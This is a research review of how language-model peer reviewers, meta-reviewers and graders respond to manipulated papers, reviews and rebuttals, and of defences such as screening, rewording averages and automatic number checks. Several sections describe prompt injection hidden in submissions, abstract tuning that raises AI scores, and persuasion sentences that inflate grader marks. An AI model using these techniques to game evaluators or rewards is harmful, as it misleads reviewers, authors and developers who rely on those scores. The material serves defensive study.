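A fairer test would change one review at a time and vary the rating and the comments separately. Suppose four reviewers give a paper 6, 6, 6 and 8. The experimenter could change one 6 to a 1, rewrite that review's comments to describe a fatal flaw, or do both. A meta-reviewer that reads the comments should change its score much more when they describe a fatal flaw than when only the rating changes. If changing the rating alone moves its score just as far, the meta-reviewer is relying on the rating.

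### Explanations for the rising scores

Li, Li and colleagues offer several explanations for why damage raised scores, and most of them fit the results poorly.

They suggest that GPT-4o detected the typos they had added to papers but treated them as already corrected. Their evidence is a pair of meta-reviews, the second of which credits the authors with "typo corrections". But the two meta-reviews are about different papers, one on constrained text generation and the other on the mathematics of training neural networks, so comparing them can't show the effect of the edit. The corrected typos may also have been in the original paper, since the human reviewers and authors never saw the edited version.

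For reviews, one suggested explanation is that the model mistook hostile or false criticism for thoroughness. That mistake would presumably have led it to believe the criticism and lower the score, but the score rose. None of the five case studies that Li, Li and colleagues print involves a hostile or false review. The false criticisms, such as a statement that the authors ran no experiments, are often easy to check, and the average paper received nearly 12 of them. GPT-4o may have recognised some as false and then taken the reviewers' genuine complaints less seriously too.

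They also propose that models prefer text written by models, which would apply to all the edits GPT-4o wrote. Other research gives this some support. In LLM-REVal, the simulated conference described earlier, Li, Gu and colleagues found that AI reviewers scored model-written papers significantly higher than matched human-written ones. Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4o's reviews of ICLR 2025 papers, but it disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers, the kind used in the meta-reviewer experiment.

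Three results from the experiment itself count against this explanation:

- When GPT-4o reviewed the same edited papers without the reviews and rebuttals, its scores fell very slightly. A preference for its own prose should have raised them in that role as well.
- Papers received about five times as many edits for typos as for missing methods, yet the scores rose by almost the same amount. If model-written text were the attraction, more of it should usually have had a larger effect, although single edits differ in length.
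- Gemini raised its scores for the damaged papers at least as much as GPT-4o did in two of the three formats. Gemini did not write the edits, so a preference for its own writing can't be the reason, though a general preference for model-written text could be.

### A problem with the baseline

Within each format, all nine shifts are differences from the same original scores. If those scores happened to be low, every edit would appear to raise the score. Chance alone could produce only a small error. If a paper's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 508 papers has a standard error of about 0.04. A difference in how the experimenters ran the original and edited versions could have a much larger effect.

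Gemini's decisions suggest that something like this happened. In the quality-scores format, all nine edits lowered its rejection rate, by 7 to 15 percentage points. The "strong reject" edit, which changes favourable ratings to the worst possible one, lowered it by 10 points. That edit should not help a paper, and no model wrote it, so a preference for model-written text can't explain the drop. The simplest explanation is that the original run rejected unusually many papers.

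The printed examples also include two meta-reviews that give the same paper different scores, a 6 and an 8, though both use the full-form format and are labelled as coming before any edit. Nguyen and Bagci reviewed their unedited papers twice to measure this variation, but the meta-reviewer experiment has no such control.

A faulty baseline would add the same amount to every shift in a format, though, so it can't explain why the shifts differ. In the full-form format, the three damaged papers and the false criticisms raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.42 to 0.48, while hostile reviews and damaged rebuttals raised them by 0.15 to 0.18. Gemini's results split into the same two groups in every format.

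The four edits with the larger effect can all make the reviews disagree with the paper. The meta-reviewer's prompts include an instruction to be cautious about any criticism that contradicts the paper without evidence. A model following this instruction might discount the original criticisms as well as the false ones. This explanation fits the typo edit least well, but that edit also replaced technical terms, such as "backpropagation" with "feedback process", so some reviews would no longer match the paper's wording.

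It would help to decide between these explanations if GPT-4o rewrote the papers neutrally, keeping the claims, methods and technical terms so that the reviews still fit. If the score still rose by about 0.4 points, rewriting alone would be enough to explain the result. If it didn't, the disagreement between paper and reviews would become the leading explanation. The experiment would also need a new run of the original papers to check the baseline, and a second neutral rewrite by another company's model to check whether GPT-4o favours its own prose.

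A newer experiment shows that neutral rewriting alone can change a model's judgment. Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Judging a Review by its Cover*, had GPT-5-mini rate the quality of 674 human reviews and 4,044 model-written versions of them. In a check of 50 pairs, annotators judged that both versions gave authors equivalent feedback 94% of the time. Yet 23 of the 29 quality measures changed significantly. For example, an overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100, while a rating of analytical depth fell by 1.2 points out of 10. Some significant changes were trivial, such as a rise of 0.012 on a five-point scale. The model rated reviews, not papers, so the results don't predict whether a meta-reviewer's score would rise or fall.

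### Damage to content and damage to style

Comparing one edit with another avoids the baseline problem, because both score changes are relative to the same original scores. Removing methods raised GPT-4o's score by 0.01 to 0.04 points more than adding typos did, and Gemini's by 0.02 to 0.08 points more. A good meta-reviewer would penalise missing methods much more heavily than typos, and neither model did. However, the edits were not equally extensive, and the human reviews still described the complete methods, which could have kept the models from lowering their scores.

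The same is true of rebuttals, where the effects of the three edits on the score differed by at most 0.05 points within each format. Empty promises therefore changed the score about as much as spelling mistakes in real answers did. In one printed example, GPT-4o listed missing detailed responses among its reasons for not giving a higher score, but the score was 6 both before and after the edit.

Gemini's results were consistent with GPT-4o's for damaged papers but not for damaged rebuttals, which lowered Gemini's scores by 0.08 to 0.18 points in two formats and made no significant difference in the third. Li, Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the two models' results as "mostly consistent". The finding that a worse rebuttal helps a paper therefore comes from GPT-4o alone, and the shifts are small enough that a poor baseline could explain them.

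How far these scores should fall is also debatable. Li, Li and colleagues expected all three edits to lower them, but rudeness or misspellings in a reply don't make the research worse. An empty answer matters if the criticism threatened the paper's main claim, but very little if the reviewer only wanted another example. ICLR accepted these papers, so many of the criticisms may have been minor.

*ReviewerToo* (2025), a study of AI reviewers on ICLR papers, found that their performance dropped after rebuttals and suggests that they defer to authors too readily. Deference would not explain GPT-4o's results as a meta-reviewer, because a model that deferred too readily should still have fewer reasons to accept a paper when its authors stop answering.

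Comparing a meta-review written before the rebuttal with one written after it would show what the rebuttal contributes. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the conference is piloting early meta-reviews, which human area chairs write and authors see before they respond. An experimenter could have a model write both meta-reviews and then vary the rebuttal.

### How the output format changes the result

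The format affected both the size of the shifts and whether they were significant. Missing methods raised GPT-4o's score by 0.36 points in the score-only format and by 0.48 in the full-form format. Of the eight edits other than "strong reject", one significantly raised acceptance in the score-only format, seven did in the full-form format, and all eight did in the quality-scores format.

Li, Li and colleagues suggest that a suitable prompt could be a partial safeguard. GPT-4o's decisions changed more in the quality-scores format than in either of the other formats, although that format looks like the best candidate judging by the overall score, which moved by less than 0.1 points whatever the edit. The same eight edits lowered the rejection rate by 4.7 to 7.9 percentage points, and the "strong reject" edit raised it by 46 points.

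That last combination is hard to believe. The contribution score fell by 0.84 on a scale of only four points. For Gemini, damaged papers moved the overall score three or four times as much as the contribution score, as one would expect from a longer scale, but for GPT-4o the contribution score moved more. The two columns of GPT-4o's results may have been swapped. If so, this format offered much less protection than the published table suggests.

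The best format also differs between the two models. With GPT-4o, damaged papers gained most when the model used the full form. With Gemini, they gained least with that form and most with the score-only format. A conference would therefore have to test its own combination of model and prompt. By contrast, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that changing the prompt did not alter the direction or significance of the effects they measured on AI reviewers. They tested single reviewers, which do not have to weigh conflicting documents.

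A stable score also isn't necessarily accurate. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, found that strict, rubric-style scoring instructions consistently made automated reviews worse, and that models did better when they could judge a paper as a whole. Tying the score to a rubric to keep it steady could therefore make the meta-reviewer worse at recognising a good paper.

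### What accepted papers leave untested

Because the experiment used only accepted papers, it can show a meta-reviewer wrongly rejecting a paper but not wrongly accepting one. It changed favourable ratings to "strong reject" but never changed unfavourable ratings to "strong accept", a change that a reviewer who is friends with the authors might make. The sample also probably contains few papers with evenly split reviews, for which a meta-reviewer's judgment matters most.

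Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored human-written ICLR 2025 papers an average of 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, but only 0.7 points higher for accepted papers. An experiment restricted to accepted papers would therefore have understated the model's average leniency by more than half.

GPT-4o also wrote meta-reviews for 230 papers from the human reviews alone. It accepted 44 (19%), while the conference had accepted 107 (47%). The conference had accepted all 44, so the model could recognise strong papers but was too strict. This is some evidence that the model wrongly accepts few papers when nobody has tampered with the inputs, but it doesn't show how the model would judge a weak paper whose reviews had been inflated.

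Among papers with similar ratings, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the meta-review contained a substantial amount of model-written text, so area chairs who used a model did not simply copy the model's harshness. This is a correlation, and chairs may use models more often for some kinds of papers than others.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and this version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, so the results come from models well behind those of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of the nine edits on a 2026 model. Single AI reviewers have since become much better at finding planted errors, so there is some reason to expect newer meta-reviewers to check criticisms against the paper more carefully. But better detection has not reliably led single reviewers to give larger penalties, and it might not lead meta-reviewers to do so either.

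Sharma and colleagues chose GPT-4o over GPT-5 because GPT-5's training data probably included the original reviews of the 2024 papers. A model that has memorized a paper's real ratings or decision could appear to resist false ones, so a repeat of the study would also need more recent papers.

Existing benchmarks for meta-reviewing mostly don't measure how a model responds to edited papers, reviews or rebuttals. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, describes an MMReview task in which a model accepts or rejects 240 papers based on their human reviews, and another benchmark, ORSUM, in which a model is given the decision and the reviews, but no rebuttal, and summarizes the reviews. A model could do well at both by following the ratings and repeating the reviewers' main points.

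Some automated research systems already use a model as meta-reviewer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which one model reviews a paper five times with the same prompt, then acts as area chair and combines the reviews. This evens out chance differences between the reviews, but if all five miss the same fault, the area chair has no criticism of it to weigh.

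Kim and colleagues designed an AI meta-reviewer with a narrower task. It checks every criticism in every review against the paper's files and judges whether each is correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. Adding false criticisms to those reviews would directly test whether a recent model can tell them from real ones.

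## What makes reviewers more robust

The safeguard with the best results so far is a check separate from the reviewer. While a language model revised research papers, a program recalculated each number from the raw data, and no planted error survived. The evidence for changing the reviewer itself is weaker. Averaging several reviews makes scores steadier but doesn't remove preferences the reviews share. Nobody appears to have tested averaging over several rewordings of a paper as a defence.

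### Averaging several reviews

To measure how much scores vary by chance, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each of their six AI reviewers review ten papers ten times each. On the ten-point scale, the scores for one paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 for four of the reviewers, 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If reviews vary independently, averaging $n$ of them divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. It would then take seven Gemini reviews to get an average as steady as one review from GPT-5.5.

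Averaging several reviews makes the score steadier but doesn't remove a preference that affects every review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident versions of papers an average score of 4.6 and the hesitant versions 4.2. Suppose the gap is 0.4 for every paper. With one review of each version, chance gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the hesitant version will often score higher. With 16 reviews of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.17, and the confident version almost always scores higher.

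Mixing different models helps only if their preferences differ. All six reviewers scored confident versions higher on average, by 0.1 to 0.8 points, so a panel of all six would still favour those versions by about 0.4 points. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers agree with one another much more than with people, so they may share other preferences too.

Combining AI reviewers can make their judgments more accurate on ordinary papers. In *ReviewerToo*, combinations of AI reviewers consistently outperformed single ones on ICLR submissions, and a meta-reviewer that drew on all of them performed best. The experiment used unedited papers, so it does not show whether combining reviewers makes them harder to sway.

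### Averaging over rewordings

Repeated reviews of one text all share whatever luck its wording brings. Dycke and Gurevych therefore recommend that anyone evaluating an AI reviewer should report its average performance over several neutral versions of each paper. In this invented example, a reviewer scores five wordings of a sound paper and the same five wordings with a planted fault:

| | Original wording | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 | Average |
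|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound paper | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Paper with fault | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |

The average score falls by 0.8 points, but an experimenter who used only the original wording would see no change and conclude that the reviewer had ignored the fault.

Rewordings can also be a better use of a fixed number of reviews. If wording adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ and each review adds another with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, then the average over $k$ wordings with $m$ reviews each has a standard deviation of

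$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{km}}.$$

Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w = 0.6$ across wordings of a paper and $\sigma_r = 0.5$ across repeated reviews of the same wording. The average of eight reviews of one wording then has a standard error of 0.63, while the average of one review of each of eight wordings has a standard error of 0.28.

A conference could apply the same idea to submissions. Suppose an author tries many abstracts and submits one that scores 7, while five neutral rewordings of it score 6, 5, 6, 6 and 5. The conference could use the average of the rewordings, 5.6, instead of the 7. This would remove an advantage that came from one lucky phrasing, but not one that came from bold claims, because a faithful rewording keeps them bold.

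Kaneko came closest to testing this defence. A search first tuned abstracts to raise a reviewer's score, and a model then paraphrased them before review, which undid part of the gain. Because a conference wouldn't know which part of a paper an author had tuned, Kaneko also tried paraphrasing one to ten randomly chosen paragraphs outside the abstract. This reduced the gain less, though the reduction grew with the number of paragraphs.

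The gain shrank even though the tuned abstract stayed the same. The search had kept the highest of many scores, and part of that score was probably luck that depended on the rest of the paper, so almost any change to the paper would reduce the gain. Kaneko's defence used a single new wording, and averaging the scores over several wordings might work better.

The rewriting model would also have to preserve the meaning of every paper. In Kaneko's human evaluation, even ordinary paraphrases of abstracts scored slightly below full marks for preserving meaning. The conference would also be scoring authors on sentences they had not written.

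### Structured and multi-agent reviewers

Some systems divide a review into smaller tasks. TreeReview breaks it into a hierarchy of questions and adds more detailed ones as it goes. MARG splits the paper among several agents, which work with specialist agents and a leader agent.

Chen and colleagues suggest that TreeReview's tree of questions may make it more robust. Papers that TreeReview had first scored below its average gained only 0.10 points on average across the six kinds of edit to their abstracts. With the other six reviewers, such papers gained about 0.3 to 0.6 points. MARG was among the most affected, even though it uses several agents.

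TreeReview's small gain may come from how the researchers split the papers. The table shows the results for more elaborate vocabulary. Chen and colleagues do not report the group sizes here, but readers can infer them from the averages.

| | TreeReview | MARG |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before the edit | 5.23 | 4.96 |
| Most common score | 5 | 5 |
| Papers in the low group | 73% | 15% |
| Average shift, low group | +0.13 | +0.73 |
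| Average shift, high group | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| Net points gained by the low group, per 100 papers | 10 | 11 |

Both systems most often give a 5. Papers with that score count as high for MARG, whose average is just below 5, but as low for TreeReview, whose average is just above 5. In TreeReview's low group, they lower the group's average gain because the papers that scored worse gained more. Per 100 papers, the two low groups gained almost the same number of points.

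TreeReview's scores were not especially stable either. Papers in its high group lost 0.46 points on average across the six edits, about as much as with OpenReviewer and more than with any other system. When Chen and colleagues searched for the best of ten abstracts, TreeReview's scores rose by 0.69 points, nearly as much as SEA's. The case for using a tree of questions to make reviewers more robust is therefore weak.

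The system also did poorly at noticing broken reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych tested it under the name TreeReviewer, running on GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.040 on their measure of how strongly a reviewer reacts to a broken link in the reasoning, while GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt scored 0.063. Both scores are close to chance, so the structure may not have made the reviewer worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

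A different structure did improve error detection. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that goes through a paper three times. It first outlines the main ideas, then takes detailed notes and looks for weaknesses, and finally writes the review. They compared it with three older systems on 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 papers. It found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim, about four times as many as the next best system.

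Part of that lead came from the underlying model, since the new system ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and the older ones on OpenAI models. Teo and colleagues therefore ran the simplest older system, LLM-Review, on Claude and also stopped it from cutting papers short. Its detection rate rose considerably, but the three-pass system stayed well ahead, so the design seems to matter too. It is unclear from this test how much of LLM-Review's improvement came from Claude and how much from reading the whole paper.

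The new system wrote four reviews of each paper, and a contradiction counted as found if any of them identified it. This is a better use of several reviews than averaging their scores, because one correct objection still counts when the other three reviews miss the problem. Even with a single review, the system's detection rate was more than 20 percentage points above those of the older systems.

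It did much worse on real mistakes. It identified the stated reason for withdrawal in 16% of papers that authors had withdrawn from a public archive, compared with 9% for the next best system. Most of these papers were in mathematics and physics, while the systems were built for machine-learning conferences, and some authors gave only vague reasons. Even so, a high detection rate for planted contradictions doesn't guarantee a high rate for real mistakes.

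### More detailed instructions

Dycke and Gurevych tested four models with both a short, general review prompt and a longer one containing the conference's guidelines. The table shows how strongly each reacted to broken reasoning.

| Model | General prompt | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.072 | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 0.063 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.018 | 0.044 |

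The general prompt did better with three of the four models, but chance alone would produce values of about 0.05, so the comparison gives no good reason to prefer either prompt. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that guidelines may distract a model, and that with Phi-4 they may also have left too little room for the paper.

Telling a model what to check has worked better than giving it general guidelines. The detailed prompt that Zubeldia and colleagues used usually helped models find more planted errors. A conference's guidelines mostly describe a good paper, so they may not prompt a model to compare the numbers in the text with those in the tables.

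A prompt can also create a bias. To check that their experiment could detect a preference for native-sounding English, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three models to weigh linguistic style heavily. GPT-5.5 then gave the higher score to the native version 6.8 times as often as to the non-native one, up from 1.3 times under the normal prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio rose from 0.9 to 4.3. A conference that asks an AI reviewer to pay more attention to writing quality could therefore disadvantage authors whose English is correct but less varied.

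### Screening for inserted instructions

Conferences can also screen papers before review. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested screening methods for reviewers that read both text and figures. A third of the test papers were clean, a third contained kinds of instructions already in the screening system's library, and a third contained kinds not in the library.

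A general-purpose content filter caught none of the manipulated papers. A language model asked to look for manipulation caught all of them but also flagged every clean paper, so it is useless for screening. The method that worked splits a paper into passages and figures and looks for close matches in the library. A language model then checks whether each match is an instruction. This method caught 92.9% of the papers with manipulated text and flagged no clean ones, for an overall accuracy of about 95%. A similar search of figures reached 93.5%.

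The method also generalised to unfamiliar instructions. Even if all its misses in the text test were unfamiliar instructions, it still caught about 86% of that group. It also flagged all 17 real papers with confirmed hidden instructions. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, found 11 of them and raised no false alarms. This result was very different from the main test, so the performance of a language-model judge seems to depend heavily on the setup.

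Reading a paper more thoroughly gave less protection. Teo and colleagues inserted text meant to influence the reviewer into 50 rejected papers and found that it strongly affected all four systems. Their own system's average score rose by only 0.26 points, compared with 0.43 for AgentReview and 1.32 for AI Reviewer. The fourth system, LLM-Review, gives no scores of its own.

The three-pass system's small average rise is misleading, because the system detected the inserted text in eight papers and treated most of these cases as serious ethical violations. If those eight papers lost four points each, the other 42 must have gained about 1.1 points on average. AgentReview's rise is small because it gives nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6.

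### Why text filters miss rewording

These methods look for text that doesn't belong in a scientific paper. A reworded abstract contains no instructions for them to detect, and its claims may be unchanged.

A filter that instead looks for unnatural prose, for example by measuring its perplexity (how unpredictable it is), could miss these edits. Kaneko's search and the one by Chen and colleagues both limited perplexity relative to the original abstract, so every abstract that raised a score had already passed such a filter. Kaneko's three annotators also rated the naturalness of the tuned abstracts at 1.6 to 1.8 out of 2, about the same as ordinary paraphrases. Li, Zhang and colleagues saw no obvious change in fluency with two of their three strategies, including the one that only paraphrased, but both changed the reviewer's judgment.

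A conference would find it harder to detect rewording than these researchers did, because it sees only the submitted version and can't check whether the abstract was more predictable in an earlier draft. It would have to set one limit on unpredictability for all papers, and a limit strict enough to catch careful rewording would probably also flag honest authors with an unusual topic or style.

Most authors revise their abstracts, and many do so with a language model. Even with a perfect detector of rewording, a conference would still have to decide whether a revision made the paper clearer or only more appealing to the AI reviewer.

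### Recalculating the numbers

Another approach is to remove errors before the paper reaches a reviewer. Nguyen and Bagci, whose AI reviewers barely lowered their scores for wrong numbers, built a tool called PaperAnchor for papers written by language models. For every number it adds or changes, the writing model must supply a recipe, a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. If the invented skin disease program identified 3,240 of 4,000 photographs correctly, the recipe would return 81%, and a figure of 84% in the paper would fail the check.

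The recipe may not contain the printed number. It must read data files that existed before the writing session and have not changed since, because otherwise the model could invent a file to support its claim.

Nguyen and Bagci then tested where in the writing process the check should run. They prepared 24 drafts from eight research projects and planted 138 errors, up to six per draft. Of these, 96 exaggerated the results of the paper's own method by 6% to 13%, and the rest changed a last digit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised every draft once under each of seven conditions, always in response to the same AI review of that draft:

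| Condition | Planted errors left per paper | Writer's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check available as a tool | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals of edits, no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by Claude Opus at the end | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic feedback after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic check that blocks bad edits | 0 | 19.9 |
| Program fills in each number | 0 | 7.8 |

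The model did no better when it could run the check as a tool than when it had no check. When the same check ran automatically, every planted error disappeared. Refusing edits at random tested whether interruption alone would make the model more careful. It removed few errors, so the model needed the information from the check, not just an interruption. Blocking an edit worked no better than sending a message afterwards and took more than twice as many turns.

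The result held when a note from the lead author told the model not to weaken the headline results. With automatic feedback, the model still corrected every exaggerated number. The result also held for a smaller and a larger Claude model, Haiku and Opus. When the check was only available as a tool, though, Haiku left about one error in seven uncorrected, while Opus left none. Nguyen and Bagci did not run those two models without the tool, so they can't say whether the tool helped.

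Every planted error replaced a number that already had a correct recipe, so the automatic check was bound to flag it. The experiment therefore shows that the writer acts on a correct warning. Nguyen and Bagci separately studied how often the warnings are correct, using numbers that writing models had produced on their own.

From a random sample of 300 such numbers, they recalculated 122 by hand, including every number that the check had flagged, and found 16 errors. The check had caught 14 but also flagged 27 correct numbers. It missed the other two because the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. For example, one recipe counted 14 data series, but the sentence referred to distinct series, and two of the 14 were variants of others. An audit by Claude Opus, which recalculated the numbers independently, caught 12 errors and flagged ten correct numbers.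 Together, the two methods caught all 16 errors.

Recalculation also can't show whether the raw data are genuine or whether a conclusion follows from a correct number. It requires access to the data, which a conference reviewer may not have. The rule about recipes also changed how the models wrote. When the review called for more analysis, they added about 31 new numbers per paper without the rule, but only 10 to 13 with it.

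### Proposals that still need a test

Dycke and Gurevych suggest using their edited papers to train AI reviewers to be more consistent. The training would need both neutral edits and edits that should change the score, because a model rewarded only for ignoring neutral edits could learn to give every paper the same score.

Kaneko proposes checking the reviews for signs that a paper was tuned. As scores rose, the reviews' text became slightly less predictable, and their tone did not become correspondingly more positive. A conference might therefore flag reviews that combine a high score with lukewarm comments. But Kaneko compared each review with a review of the original paper, which a conference would not have. Human reviewers also give high scores in mildly worded reviews, so the method's usefulness would depend on its false alarm rate.

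Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend testing every AI reviewer on reworded papers before a conference uses it, and warn against comparing raw scores from different models. On nearly identical papers, GPT-5.5 gave an average score of 3.6 and Qwen3 VL gave 8.0. Subtracting each model's usual score would put the two models' scores on a common scale, but it wouldn't change the gap between a model's scores for confidently and hesitantly worded versions of a paper, because both would drop by the same amount.

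## Consequences for using language models as evaluators

The harm from a score shift depends on how people use the score. A conference compares it with an acceptance threshold, an automated research system may use it to choose between drafts, and developers may train a model to raise it. A half-point shift often doesn't change a conference's decision, but even a smaller error can push a model in the same direction thousands of times during training.

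### Half a point near the acceptance threshold

Suppose one AI reviewer decides alone and accepts every paper that it scores above 6 out of 10. Its scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 0.5, about what Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured for four of their six reviewers. An author then edits a paper, which raises its average score by 0.5 points.

| Average score before the edit | Chance of acceptance before | Chance of acceptance after | Gain in percentage points |
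|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 5.0 | 2% | 16% | 14 |
| 5.75 | 31% | 69% | 38 |
| 6.5 | 84% | 98% | 14 |
| 7.5 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |

The edit barely changes the chance of acceptance for a very weak or very strong paper, but it more than doubles the chance for a paper just below the threshold. If the conference averages the AI score with three human scores, the edit raises the average by only 0.125 points. The largest possible gain in the chance of acceptance then falls to about 10 percentage points, assuming that the average also varies by 0.5. If the conference has a fixed number of places, it must also reject another paper for each one accepted because of the edit.

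Leysen and colleagues measured this effect in their simulated conference. Each accepted paper had included a statement that its authors used no AI. They replaced it with a statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, and that the authors had reviewed each step. The last column of the table shows how many more of these papers the conference rejected with the new statement than when it reviewed them again unchanged.

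| AI reviewer | Average fall in rating (0 to 10) | Additional rejections, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.19 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.48 | 16 |
| Jev, most likely rating | 0.11 | 13 |
| Jev, expected rating | 0.44 | 77 |

Argon's ratings fell more than twice as far as Sonnet's, but the two reviewers rejected about the same share of papers. The average shift in ratings is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions change. The intervals are too wide (7 to 33 points for Sonnet) to tell which reviewer does more harm.

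Jev is a model that returns a probability for each of the six possible ratings instead of writing text. A conference could use the most likely rating, which often stays the same when the probabilities change a little, or the average rating weighted by the probabilities, which took 111 different values. With the average, many accepted papers were just above the boundary, and the statement lowered the rating of nearly every paper. As a result, 77% of the accepted papers lost their place when the average was used, compared with 13% when the most likely rating was used on the same reviews.

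These figures apply when only one paper discloses an AI agent. Leysen and colleagues did not test what happens when many do.

### When people make the decision

At most conferences, an area chair makes the recommendation and can ignore an inflated review. Real conferences provide only indirect evidence of how often AI reviews influence decisions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study by Russo and colleagues, who estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. Papers with such a review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than matched papers, and 4.9 points higher if they were borderline. The threshold example also predicts a larger effect on borderline papers. However, the researchers had to infer which reviews were AI-assisted, and reviewers who use AI may be more lenient even without it.

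A randomised experiment avoids the second problem. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied ICML 2026 papers whose authors had agreed to let reviewers use language models in limited ways. They switched a random 1,686 of these papers to the policy that bans models and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. These figures give a rough 95% interval of −2.7 to +1.7 percentage points for the effect of the permissive policy on acceptance.

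Many reviewers broke the rules, which weakens the comparison. In a survey, 22.5% of reviewers banned from using a model said they had used one. But a detector classified 59% of reviews of the switched papers as human-written, compared with 37% for the rest, so the policies did change reviewers' behavior. The experiment is fairly good evidence that letting reviewers use a model to understand papers and polish their prose hardly affects decisions. It does not test what happens when an area chair receives an AI review with an inflated score.

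AAAI-26 gave decision-makers complete AI reviews, but without scores. In the survey by Biswas and colleagues, 13.8% of committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. People may not notice when a review has influenced them, so the true share could be higher. The AI review could also have been right in some of the reported cases.

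### Revising a paper until the score stops rising

Some automated research systems repeatedly review and revise their own drafts. One such system, ARIS, described in a survey by Kong and colleagues, worked on a draft overnight and raised its score from 5.0 to 7.5. It also ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims, so the paper may have become much better. The score alone cannot show how much of the rise came from those changes.

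The PaperAnchor reviews make it possible to estimate how often a system like this would choose the more accurate of two drafts. Suppose the drafts are identical except that one contains planted wrong numbers, and the system keeps the draft with the higher score. Nguyen and Bagci report how far wrong numbers lower the score and how much two reviews of an unedited paper usually differ. If those differences follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times their average size. The chance that the correct draft wins is then

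$$\Phi\left(\frac{\text{fall in score}}{1.25 \times \text{average gap between two reviews}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct draft beats one wrong number | 51% | 50% | 59% |
| Correct draft beats five wrong numbers | 67% | 63% | 91% |

When there is one wrong number, the two smaller models choose correctly no more often than chance. Opus usually chooses correctly when there are five wrong numbers, because its scores vary less from one review to the next.

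Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored confident versions 0.4 points higher than hesitant ones. By the same calculation, a system using that model would choose the confident version about 72% of the time. This is only a rough comparison because the models and papers differ, but it suggests that such a system could select for tone more reliably than for correct numbers.

One would therefore expect repeated revision to make papers sound better while their numbers drift away from the data. Nguyen and Bagci expected the same and tested it on ten research projects with public results. Haiku or Sonnet revised a paper for four rounds, and in each round a Sonnet reviewer chose the best of three drafts. In the control, the writing model made general revisions and the experimenters kept a random draft.

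The drift did not appear. Haiku's papers gained about 6 points out of 100 during the revisions, but fresh reviews of the first and last drafts showed no reliable improvement with either writer. Much of the apparent gain probably came from keeping drafts that had scored high by chance. Revising for a reviewer did not consistently raise the error rate among new numbers either. In a random sample, about 4% of the numbers that the writers had added or changed were wrong. Papers revised for a reviewer had more errors in total, but only because they contained more numbers.

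A reviewer can only select from the drafts it receives, and these writers rarely produced a wrong number. A longer search, a writer that often exaggerated, or a writer trained to get high scores would give the reviewer more bad drafts to choose from. The experiment shows that four rounds of selection are not enough to corrupt the results reported by a mostly accurate writer, but they also did not improve its papers much.

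### Grading answers and supplying rewards

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, and sometimes use the grades as rewards in training. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasive language raises these grades. They had GPT-4o write solutions to questions from six mathematics benchmarks, with deliberate errors. They then added sentences that used one of seven persuasion techniques but did not make the mathematics more correct. Fourteen models graded the solutions from 0 to 5.

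For four of the graders, Hwang and colleagues compare the average grade on each benchmark with and without each technique, giving 24 comparisons per technique. Appeals to reciprocity, which mention the effort behind an answer to encourage a fair return, raised the average in 23 comparisons. Appeals to consistency, which suggest that the grader has approved similar reasoning before, raised it in 22.

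A technique with no effect would still raise about half of the averages by chance. Claims that most people agree with the solution raised the average in 11 of the 24 comparisons, and appeals to pity raised it in seven, so there is no sign that either helps. This also shows that extra text alone doesn't raise the grade.

The largest rise in scores was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was the most resistant, with a maximum rise of 4.2%. Larger models were not necessarily more resistant, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reacted more strongly to appeals to consistency than the 14-billion-parameter version on all six benchmarks.

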